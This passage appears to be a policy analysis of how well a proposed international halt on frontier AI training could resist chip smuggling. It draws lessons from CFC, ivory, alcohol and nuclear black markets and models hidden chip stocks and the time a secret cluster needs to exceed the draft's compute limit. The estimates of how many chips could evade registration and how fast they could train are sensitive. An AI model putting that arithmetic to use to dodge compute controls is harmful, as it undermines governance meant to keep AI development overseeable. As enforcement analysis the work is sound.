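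Other people might accept the risk because of what they could gain. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if it succeeds and cures ageing. Launching it then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. For someone with ten years left, that threshold rises to more than 99%. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and the more detailed versions of his model often favour some delay. Still, an old and very rich person could accept most of MIRI's warning and want to buy chips anyway.

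Even a government that fully believed the warning might secretly buy chips as insurance, so that it could rejoin the race quickly if the halt collapsed. It might not plan to use them otherwise, but a rival that discovered them would have good reason to suspect a secret training project and start its own stockpile.

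## What bans on other goods did to their black markets

Economic theory doesn't settle whether a ban would shrink the black market for AI chips, partly because nobody knows how the remaining buyers would respond to higher prices. Earlier bans on other goods provide some evidence. The ban on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, began in rich countries and eventually covered nearly the whole world. During a ban on ivory, governments allowed one large legal sale. American Prohibition outlawed the sale of something that millions of people wanted and many could make at home. The black market in nuclear technology had only a few buyers, but any of them might have ended up with a bomb.

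AI chips have something in common with each of these goods, but they don't closely match any of them:

| | CFCs | Ivory | Alcohol | Uranium centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of making | Easy for a chemical plant | Easy for poachers | Easy at home | Hard, but workshops can make parts | Extremely hard |
| Producers | Chemical firms in many countries | Many poachers | Almost anyone | A few states and their suppliers | A handful of factories |
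| Buyers | Millions | Many | Millions | A few governments | Many now, few for forbidden training |
| Durability | Keeps in a cylinder, leaks in use | Lasts for generations | Gone once drunk | Years | A few years in use |
| Ease of hiding | Easy to ship, but detectable in the air | Easy | Easy | Parts are easy, a full plant is harder | Small sets are easy, large clusters are harder |
| Can one violation do the harm? | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |

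### CFC smuggling into rich countries

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten years longer than rich countries to phase them out. The European Union ended most production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, but factories in Russia, China and elsewhere kept making CFCs. As with AI chips today, smugglers could buy the goods legally in one country and sell them in another where buyers couldn't get them.

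Mark-ups on other banned goods were far higher than on smuggled chips. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the EU when dealers passed it off as recycled, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). Smuggled AI chips have typically sold for no more than about twice what the server maker charged.

The methods were similar, though. Some smugglers told American customs that their CFCs were only passing through to Latin America, then sold them in the United States. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes and filed false papers to show that it had re-exported them. Other smugglers labelled the gas as a legal substitute, or put a layer of legal cylinders by the container door in case an inspector looked inside.

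Officials seized only a small part of this trade. The Minnesota Daily reported in the 1990s that American authorities had confiscated 1.5 million pounds of CFCs, less than 8% of the estimated 20 million pounds that had entered the country in the previous year alone. Epoch AI's central guess at the detection rate for smuggled chips is about 25%. The two rates measure different things, because people can learn about a shipment that nobody seizes. But like chip smugglers, CFC smugglers moved bulky industrial goods with invoices and shipping papers, so they may be a better guide to chip smuggling than the tax evaders and corporate fraudsters Epoch AI used.

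American prosecutors had more success later. Between 1998 and mid-2003, they won convictions or guilty pleas from 119 defendants, who received a total of 76 years in prison. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that sent undercover investigators to meet smugglers, believes these cases were an effective deterrent. For comparison, the US government counted 17 defendants in its chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

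### The end of legal CFC production

Smugglers at first got most of their CFCs from Russia. In the late 1990s, donor countries and an international environmental fund agreed to pay seven Russian companies a total of about $26 million to stop making them. The companies received the money after closing their plants, and the World Bank planned to monitor the sites for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

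Russian output of ozone-depleting substances doubled just before the plants closed, from about 14,000 tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000, measured by potential damage to the ozone layer. The figures are from the World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004). The companies may have been stockpiling to sell after the deadline, much as buyers rushed to get Samsung's memory before the American controls on it took effect. A general recovery in Russian industry could also have raised output.

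Buying out chipmakers in a similar way would cost far more. The Russian closures cost less than Nvidia now earns in revenue in an hour. MIRI's draft agreement avoids most of this cost by letting factories continue under monitoring, but a production ban would not.

By the late 1990s China had replaced Russia as the main source of smuggled CFCs. Its annual CFC production had risen from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, which was legal because China counted as a developing country. When limits on developing countries began in 1999, smugglers started selling to those countries too. They took about 880 tonnes from Nepal into India between early 1999 and mid-2000, some of it by handcart. However, India taxed CFC imports at 54% and Nepal at only 5%, so these smugglers were partly evading a tariff and would have had a reason to smuggle even without a phase-out.

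China's export licences for CFCs did not stop determined smugglers. One company offered illegal CFCs to the Environmental Investigation Agency's investigators in 1997 and 1998, and again in 2005 under a new name. By then it had used up its export licence, so it proposed to pack the CFCs as a legal refrigerant. China closed its CFC plants by 2007, three years early, with money from a fund set up under the Montreal Protocol.

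Estimates of the worldwide black market fell as legal production did:

| Period | CFCs smuggled each year | Compared with the legal trade |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Up to 38,000 tons | 20% of legal commerce |
| Early 2000s | 20,000 tons | 20% of global production |
| 2006 | Up to 14,000 tonnes, into developing countries | Not given |

The first and last estimates come from *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the industry group EFCTC, and the middle one comes from Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South*. The estimates are rough, and two are upper limits, but they suggest that the black market stayed at about a fifth the size of the legal one as both shrank. That makes sense if smugglers mostly diverted CFCs from legal factories. Demand was also falling as people replaced old refrigerators and cars, so the closures were not the only cause of the decline.

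This is fairly good evidence that today's chip smuggling would shrink if the legal supply of chips shrank. It is less encouraging for a training ban that keeps the chip factories open, because smugglers could still divert chips from a large legal supply. Inspectors would then have to track chips much better than customs officers tracked CFCs.

### Illegal CFC-11 production under a worldwide ban

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol prohibited making CFCs for ordinary uses worldwide. Smugglers could no longer buy from legal factories, so anyone supplying the black market had to make the gas illegally.

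Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found evidence in air samples from remote stations that some people were producing CFC-11 despite the ban. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast after that. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew by 50%, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants from eastern Asia.

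Montzka and colleagues calculated that CFC-11 emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way. Changes in air circulation could account for as much as half of that. Old foam and equipment still contained a lot of CFC-11, but it was unlikely to have suddenly started leaking that much faster. The team concluded that somebody was probably making more, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

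Other scientists later traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern mainland China. The Environmental Investigation Agency interviewed 21 companies across China, and 18 confirmed they used CFC-11 to make foam. The gas is cheap and works well for this. Traders said most of China's rigid-foam industry used it.

Illegal production was probably much larger than the rise in emissions, because most of the CFC-11 in insulating foam stays in the foam for years. Later estimates put production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Even the low end is higher than the estimate for smuggling in 2006, and the high end is more than twice the peak estimate from the 1990s. A nearly universal ban ended the legal supply that smugglers had relied on, but it did not permanently end the black market.

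China's government began nationwide inspections in 2018, after the findings became public. Annual emissions from eastern China fell from about 15,000 tonnes in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019, and global emissions returned to roughly their level before the increase. Inspectors had found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so many producers may have stopped for fear of being caught.

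That supports the argument that a halt would work better if China helped to enforce it. It also shows that even when a national government takes part, its companies may break the rules and local officials might prefer to overlook it. In 2016, environmental officials in Shandong, a centre of foam production, had already reported large-scale illegal use of CFC-11, but the treaty's own monitoring system still missed it.

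The comparison does not hold for production, because a chemical company can make CFC-11 from widely available ingredients, while a secret factory for advanced AI chips would need equipment that only a few companies can supply. If inspectors controlled the existing chip factories, illegal producers could not easily replace them the way CFC-11 producers replaced theirs.

Chips are also harder to detect than CFCs. CFCs eventually escape into the air, where scientists can measure them without permission from the country that released them. A hidden data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but it releases nothing that an observatory in Hawaii could trace to it. Even with measurements from the air, more than five years passed between the start of the increase in CFC-11 and its publication. The damage to the ozone layer built up slowly enough to make that delay tolerable, but a cluster of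 1,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft in 12 days.

### A legal ivory sale during a ban

Most international trade in ivory has been illegal since 1990 under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. In 2008 the treaty's members let Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe make a one-time sale of ivory to China and Japan. According to Save the Elephants' *Researchers Suggest ‘Legalization Trial’ Escalates Elephant Poaching*, supporters hoped the legal ivory would lower the price and drive poachers out of business.

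The opposite seems to have happened. In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) compared poaching at sites across Africa and Asia before and after the sale. They used an event study, which looks for a change at the time of an event that earlier trends can't explain. The proportion of elephants killed by poachers jumped after the sale and stayed high, and the increase began at almost the same time across Africa. Illegal ivory production rose by 66%, according to a summary published by PBS. Hsiang and Sekar also estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%.

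Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016) suggests two possible explanations for the growth of the black market after a legal sale of ivory. The sale may have attracted customers who had been unwilling to buy an illegal product. It also made smuggled ivory easier to pass off as legal, which lowered the smugglers' risks and costs.

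The study's main weakness is that there was only one sale and it affected the whole ivory market at once, so nobody can compare the result with a similar market that had no sale. Anything else that made ivory more attractive in 2008, the year of a global financial crisis, could have produced the same jump. Chinese consumers were also getting richer, though a gradual rise in income would not easily explain a sudden change. Recorded seizures can also increase because customs officers search harder.

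Hsiang and Sekar tested several of these alternatives and found no matching change in natural elephant deaths, the poaching of other species or Chinese purchases of other precious materials. This makes a general increase in poaching or in demand for luxury goods less likely, but it can't exclude a cause that affected only ivory. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that legal sales always reduce smuggling, but it is weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

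The point about cover is the more relevant one for AI chips, because smuggled H200s can be hidden among licensed ones. A halt would reduce this problem by keeping legal chips in declared facilities and listing them in a register. A poached tusk can look just like a legal one, but an inspector can check a chip's serial number and, if the chip works, its secret key.

The demand explanation applies less well to chips. A legal sale may have made ivory seem more respectable, but Chinese developers already knew Nvidia's chips were useful and wanted them. A company that avoids smuggled chips for fear of American sanctions has no obvious reason to start buying them after a legal sale. It might if it built a business around licensed H200s and then lost its supply, which is a risk now that Nvidia has stopped shipping them.

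Supply matters even more. Poachers could meet new demand by killing more elephants, but under a halt, chip smugglers could get new supply only by diverting chips from monitored factories or data centres.

### Alcohol under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the United States banned making, transporting and selling alcohol, but not drinking it. There are no reliable records of illegal sales, so researchers have had to estimate consumption indirectly. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. If drinking causes a fairly constant number of deaths and arrests per litre, a fall in those numbers shows roughly how much less people drank.

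"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" estimates that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It hardly changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its old level.

These indicators can mislead because police may change how often they arrest drunks, and badly made illegal spirits can kill more people per litre than legal ones. Alcohol-related deaths also reflect heavy drinking more than occasional drinking.

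Later research found smaller effects. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on consumption and might even have increased it. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) estimated that it reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by drinking, by about 10% to 20%. Cirrhosis had already declined before 1920, possibly in part because of earlier federal restrictions, so some of the first big drop in drinking may have had causes other than Prohibition itself.

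Miron offers several possible reasons for such a small effect. Drinkers may not have cared much about price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Prices may not have risen much, because illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. He finds some support for this last explanation in the data.

Even on Miron and Zwiebel's higher estimate of its effect, Prohibition created a huge black market while reducing how much alcohol people drank. If consumption settled at 65% of its old level, buyers would have spent more than before as long as prices rose by at least 54%. A ban on all AI chips could likewise leave fewer chips in use, nearly all of them illegal. A training ban is different because most owners could keep using their chips legally.

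The recovery in drinking is only limited evidence that a halt would also weaken after a successful start. Illegal brewers and distillers could expand because they needed only common ingredients and simple equipment. Chip smugglers under a halt could not expand in the same way, because they would mostly be selling off a fixed stock.

Algorithms resemble home-made alcohol more than chips do, because a researcher can often develop an algorithm on a few legal chips and then easily copy and share it. Prohibition is therefore a poor guide to controlling chips but a reasonable warning about trying to control AI research.

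### The A. Q. Khan nuclear network

The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan helped build his country's uranium-enrichment programme, then sold the technology abroad. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan and his suppliers approached Iran, Libya and North Korea with goods ranging from centrifuge drawings to complete plants, and also had plans for a bomb to sell.

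According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples from A.Q. Khan's network in the late 1980s. The network is believed to have given North Korea about two dozen centrifuges and some measurement equipment around 2000. Libya was still receiving parts in 2003, so the foreign sales lasted about 15 years. Laufer (2005) warns in a chronology for the Carnegie Endowment that the full extent of Khan's dealings is unknown.

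Khan's network got around international export controls by obtaining equipment through front companies and suppliers in several countries, including a company in Malaysia that made centrifuges. The CIA eventually infiltrated that company, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. This led to the October 2003 seizure of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later, and Pakistan placed Khan under house arrest early in 2004.

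American intelligence had penetrated part of Khan's network by 2000, and shutting it down took about three more years. Some of Khan's associates seem to have escaped the police and could have resumed the business, according to the Independent Institute's account of a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. RUSI finds that no network quite like Khan's has appeared in the two decades since.

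Of the four cases, Khan's network is the closest to the most dangerous part of a chip black market. It had few buyers, governments protected them, and one successful buyer might have been enough to cause a disaster. Khan also used ordinary companies in third countries to hide where equipment was going, as chip smugglers do. Intelligence agencies succeeded by getting inside the network, which suggests that informants and undercover officers would be important under a halt too.

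Chips should be easier to control than centrifuges in one respect. Iran used the drawings and samples it received to develop at least ten centrifuge models, so stopping Khan could not take away its ability to make them. A country that received 1,000 smuggled H100s could not use them to build a chip factory, so if inspectors seized them, it would have to smuggle in more.

The large legal trade in AI chips also makes them harder to control. Thousands of companies can lawfully buy the chips, and still could under a training ban, so inspectors would have to distinguish a secret project's order from many ordinary ones. By contrast, any shipment of uranium centrifuges is suspicious because few organisations have a lawful reason to buy them.

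The biggest difference is probably time. Khan's customers still needed uranium, a working plant and years of engineering after they received centrifuges, so intelligence agencies could miss the first deliveries and still have a chance to intervene. A buyer of finished AI chips could start training as soon as they were installed, though a model just over the draft's limit would not necessarily be dangerous. The last part of the Khan investigation took three years, and a chip smuggling investigation that long could easily finish after the trained model had spread.

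## How large a black market under a halt could be

Depending on the assumptions, the hidden stock of chips under a halt could be anywhere from about 10,000 H100e to more than a million. Even 10,000 would be enough for a forbidden training run if one group had them all. The size of the stock depends on how many chips escape registration at the start, how quickly they fail, and how many more leak out later:

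*hidden stock next year = hidden stock this year × (1 − share that fails) + chips that leak during the year*

### Chips hidden at the start

By Epoch AI's central estimate, the 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), just over 60 very large data centres account for about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power as of July 2026. That implies the stock has roughly doubled to about 44 million, though this figure is rough because some of those data centres are still under construction.

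Estimating from growth rates leads to a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so companies must have added about 15 million H100e. The amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that growth continued through 2026, the stock would have reached about 40 million H100e by the end of July and close to 60 million by the end of the year.

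| Share that escapes | Of 22 million H100e (end of 2025) | Of 44 million H100e (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 44,000 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 440,000 |
| 3% | 660,000 | 1.3 million |

These totals count chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some that nobody has switched on yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and it covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Both problems matter little compared with the uncertainty about the share that would escape, which varies by a factor of 30 in the table.

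A member of MIRI's team guessed in November 2025 that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would evade a halt, or about 0.05% to 2.3% of the stock at the time. The same shares of a stock of 44 million would be about 20,000 to 1 million, so the guess may already be too low if the number of hidden chips grows in proportion to the stock.

They might not increase that fast. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and inspectors could count most of their chips fairly easily. Some of the growth also comes from chips that rarely pass through a reseller. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs it makes for Google equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

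If those five companies declared all their chips, any hidden chips would have to come from the other 29% of the world's stock. The other owners would have to hide about 3.4% of their chips to keep 1% of the world's stock hidden, and about a tenth to keep 3% hidden. A tenth would be a lot for inspectors to miss, but these owners include the small and unknown companies whose chips are hardest to trace.

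### Failures and later leaks

Hidden chips would gradually fail, but nobody seems to have good data on how fast. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at 3 to 6 years. If chips failed at a steady rate, an average life of six years would mean about 15% failed each year, and an average of three years would mean about 28%. But companies also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. Someone who couldn't buy replacements would keep using the old ones, so the failure rate for hidden chips could be well below 15%.

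The table shows what happens to a hidden stock under different assumptions. Most rows start with 200,000 H100e, a little under 1% of the 2025 total.

| Hidden at the start | Fail each year | Leak each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5% | None | 155,000 | 120,000 |
| 200,000 | 15% | None | 89,000 | 39,000 |
| 200,000 | 30% | None | 34,000 | 6,000 |
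| 200,000 | 15% | 20,000 | 163,000 | 146,000 |
| 22,000 | 15% | 20,000 | 84,000 | 111,000 |
| 200,000 | 15% | 440,000 | 1.7 million | 2.4 million |

With no new supply, the hidden stock shrinks in every case, though at a 5% annual failure rate more than half of it remains after ten years. If 20,000 H100e a year leaked into it from a monitored stock of 20 million, or one in a thousand, then at a 15% failure rate the hidden stock would eventually settle at about 133,000 H100e (20,000 ÷ 0.15), however many chips escaped at the start. If inspectors did very well at first and only 22,000 escaped, the black market would grow toward that level.

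The last row shows what would happen if chips leaked as they do today. Epoch AI's central estimates put smuggling into China at about 3% of the computing power added worldwide in each of 2024 and 2025. If factories kept producing at their 2025 rate and the same share leaked, the hidden stock would grow by about 440,000 H100e a year. The black market would therefore end up larger than today's if a halt let the factories run but tracked their chips no better than export officers do now.

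A steady failure rate may also make the problem look easier than it is, because chips in storage hardly wear out. If a group ran 10,000 chips and 15% failed each year, it would need 1,500 replacements a year, so 7,500 spares in a warehouse would keep the cluster at full strength for five years.

### Time needed for a forbidden run

A hidden cluster's size determines how quickly it could break the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues give training times for clusters of different sizes, and their figures follow a simple rule:

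*days to reach 10^24 FLOP = 11,700 ÷ number of H100e*

By this rule, a single H100 would need 32 years, while a cluster of 100,000 would need less than three hours.

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reaches the legal limit about twice as fast. If the chips used 16-bit arithmetic and reached only 35% of their theoretical speed, every run would take almost three times as long. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would still need less than four days, but one of 100 would need about 11 months. These times exclude setting up the cluster, preparing the data and recovering from failed attempts.

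Even 10,000 H100e, the low end of the MIRI researcher's guess, could therefore be used to exceed the limit in a few days if the chips were in one place. But the researcher thought there would probably be too few unmonitored chips to be a major concern. Both can be true, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would not necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they would expect danger with 2025 algorithms, and anyone can already download models trained with more compute than the limit allows.

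A secret project that wanted to go well beyond existing models would need a much larger run, and for that the size of the hidden stock matters a great deal:

| Size of run | On 10,000 H100e | On 89,000 H100e | On 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's limit) | 1.2 days | 3 hours | Half an hour |
| 10^25 FLOP (first passed by GPT-4) | 12 days | 1.3 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 117 days | 13 days | 2.3 days |
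| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 131 days | 23 days |

The middle column shows what would remain of 200,000 H100e after five years at a 15% failure rate. At the low end of the guess, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, during which someone might find the cluster. At the high end, it would take about three weeks.

Better algorithms would shorten these times for a model of a given ability. If 15% of the chips fail each year, the hidden stock becomes less capable only if algorithms improve by less than about 18% a year. They have recently been improving about threefold a year. The MIRI researcher guessed that progress would slow to about a third of that rate without the top 500 researchers, so that a threefold gain would take three years. Algorithms would then still improve by about 44% a year, and the shrinking stock would become about 23% more capable every year. The danger from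 hidden chips would fade with time only if a halt strongly restricted research as well as chips.

### Scattered and gathered chips

The total number of hidden chips is a poor measure of what any one group could do with them, since 200,000 H100e could belong to 12,500 owners with 16 each or to 20 owners with 10,000 each.

Today's black market has many small sellers, but some sales have been large. Epoch AI lists several sales and orders that journalists uncovered in 2024. The last column assumes that all the chips were H100s and went into one cluster.

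| Sale | Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A month's sales for many dealers | Dozens (50 assumed) | 234 days |
| Usual orders from one vendor's customers | 200 to 300 | 39 to 58 days |
| A single order described by another vendor | 2,000 | 6 days |
| An order for an electrical-appliance company | 2,400 | 5 days |
| The largest deal by a named trader | 4,800 | 2.4 days |

A buyer who could place one of these larger orders under a halt would not need chips from anyone else. Even a customer with an ordinary order of 200 or 300 chips could break the limit within two months. Scattering chips therefore protects a halt only if each set is very small.

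Collecting a large cluster from small sellers would be risky for the buyer. A group buying 10,000 chips in lots of 250 would have to make 40 purchases. If each had an independent 5% chance of exposing the group, the chance of exposure would be about 87%, compared with about 23% for five purchases of 2,000. Police sting operations could make small sellers more dangerous to deal with, but would do less to stop a company that had hidden 10,000 of its own chips before the halt, because those chips would already be in one place.

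The group would also have to make the chips work together. A mixture of A100s, H100s and gaming chips is harder to use for one training run than a set of identical servers, because the slower chips delay the faster ones. Large runs also need fast network equipment between the servers, and people who can set it up and maintain it.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would also need about 14 megawatts of electricity, since each chip uses about 700 watts and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips do. That is somewhat more than the 10 megawatts in Koopmanschap and Barten's account. A cluster of newer chips, such as B200s, would need less power for the same amount of computing.

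A secret project could break the limit with a data centre far smaller than the largest legal ones. The leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Inspectors should find a site like that easily, but one a hundredth the size could complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks.

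There is also less evidence about small clusters than about large ones. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could register most of the world's chips quickly, based on a statistical curve fitted to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. But that dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it leaves out any system with less than 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. They are probably right that a few large sites hold most of the chips, since other data also show that a few companies own most of them, but the curve is weaker evidence of how many clusters of 100 or 1,000 H100e exist.

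### Known uses of smuggled chips

Journalists and prosecutors have learned much more about how smugglers obtained chips than about what the final buyers did with them. In the best-known report of large-scale training, from late 2025, DeepSeek was said to be using thousands of smuggled Blackwells. If it had 2,000 B200s, they would equal about 5,000 H100e and could reach the draft's limit in a little over two days.

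The appliance company's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to a news report quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch AI leaves out diversions known to have failed, so the visit apparently didn't stop this one. The report doesn't establish what the company used the chips for or whether it kept them together.

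At the other end of the scale, C4ADS found procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. Even in a single cluster, 56 H100s would take about seven months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

If the report about DeepSeek is accurate, a capable company can turn smuggled chips into a useful training cluster. But DeepSeek is an established developer with its own engineers, and training large models is legal in China, so it could recruit openly and didn't need to hide its work from Chinese inspectors. A group under a halt would have to do the same work in secret, and the smuggling record contains no good example of this.

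### What smuggling tells us about each assumption

The share of chips that escapes control at the start of a halt is probably the most important unknown. Smuggled chips were about 1% to 7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's full range. They left the official supply chain while governments were trying to stop only one country from getting them. The share under a halt could be lower or higher, because many owners of smuggled chips in China might register them in return for an amnesty, while companies that have never smuggled chips might hide ones they bought legally.

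Smuggling is better evidence about later leaks. In 2024 and 2025, 3% of new computing power reached China illegally, which is a reasonable estimate of how much leaks when nobody tracks chips after their first sale. Inspectors who tracked every chip from the factory should do much better, but there is no record of anyone trying this on a large scale, so we don't know whether they would lose one chip in a hundred or one in ten thousand. At 2025 production levels, those rates would mean losing about 150,000 or 1,500 H100e a year.

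Evidence from chip smuggling shows very little about how fast chips fail. China's repair trade suggests that owners can keep some chips working without Nvidia's help, but nobody has published how many survive. A halt would provide better data, because the draft requires officials to certify the destruction of every broken chip. After a year or two, inspectors could calculate a failure rate for chips in monitored data centres and use it to estimate how quickly hidden chips were failing, though hidden chips might last longer if their owners used them less, or fail sooner without proper cooling and spare parts.

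The size of the largest hidden cluster matters more than any of these for whether someone could break the training limit, but the formula for the hidden stock doesn't include it. Past sales show that a buyer could get several thousand chips in one deal when dealers could advertise and the police left them alone. It's unclear from those sales whether such deals would still happen once Chinese police were looking for them, or how many companies would secretly keep a few thousand chips of their own.
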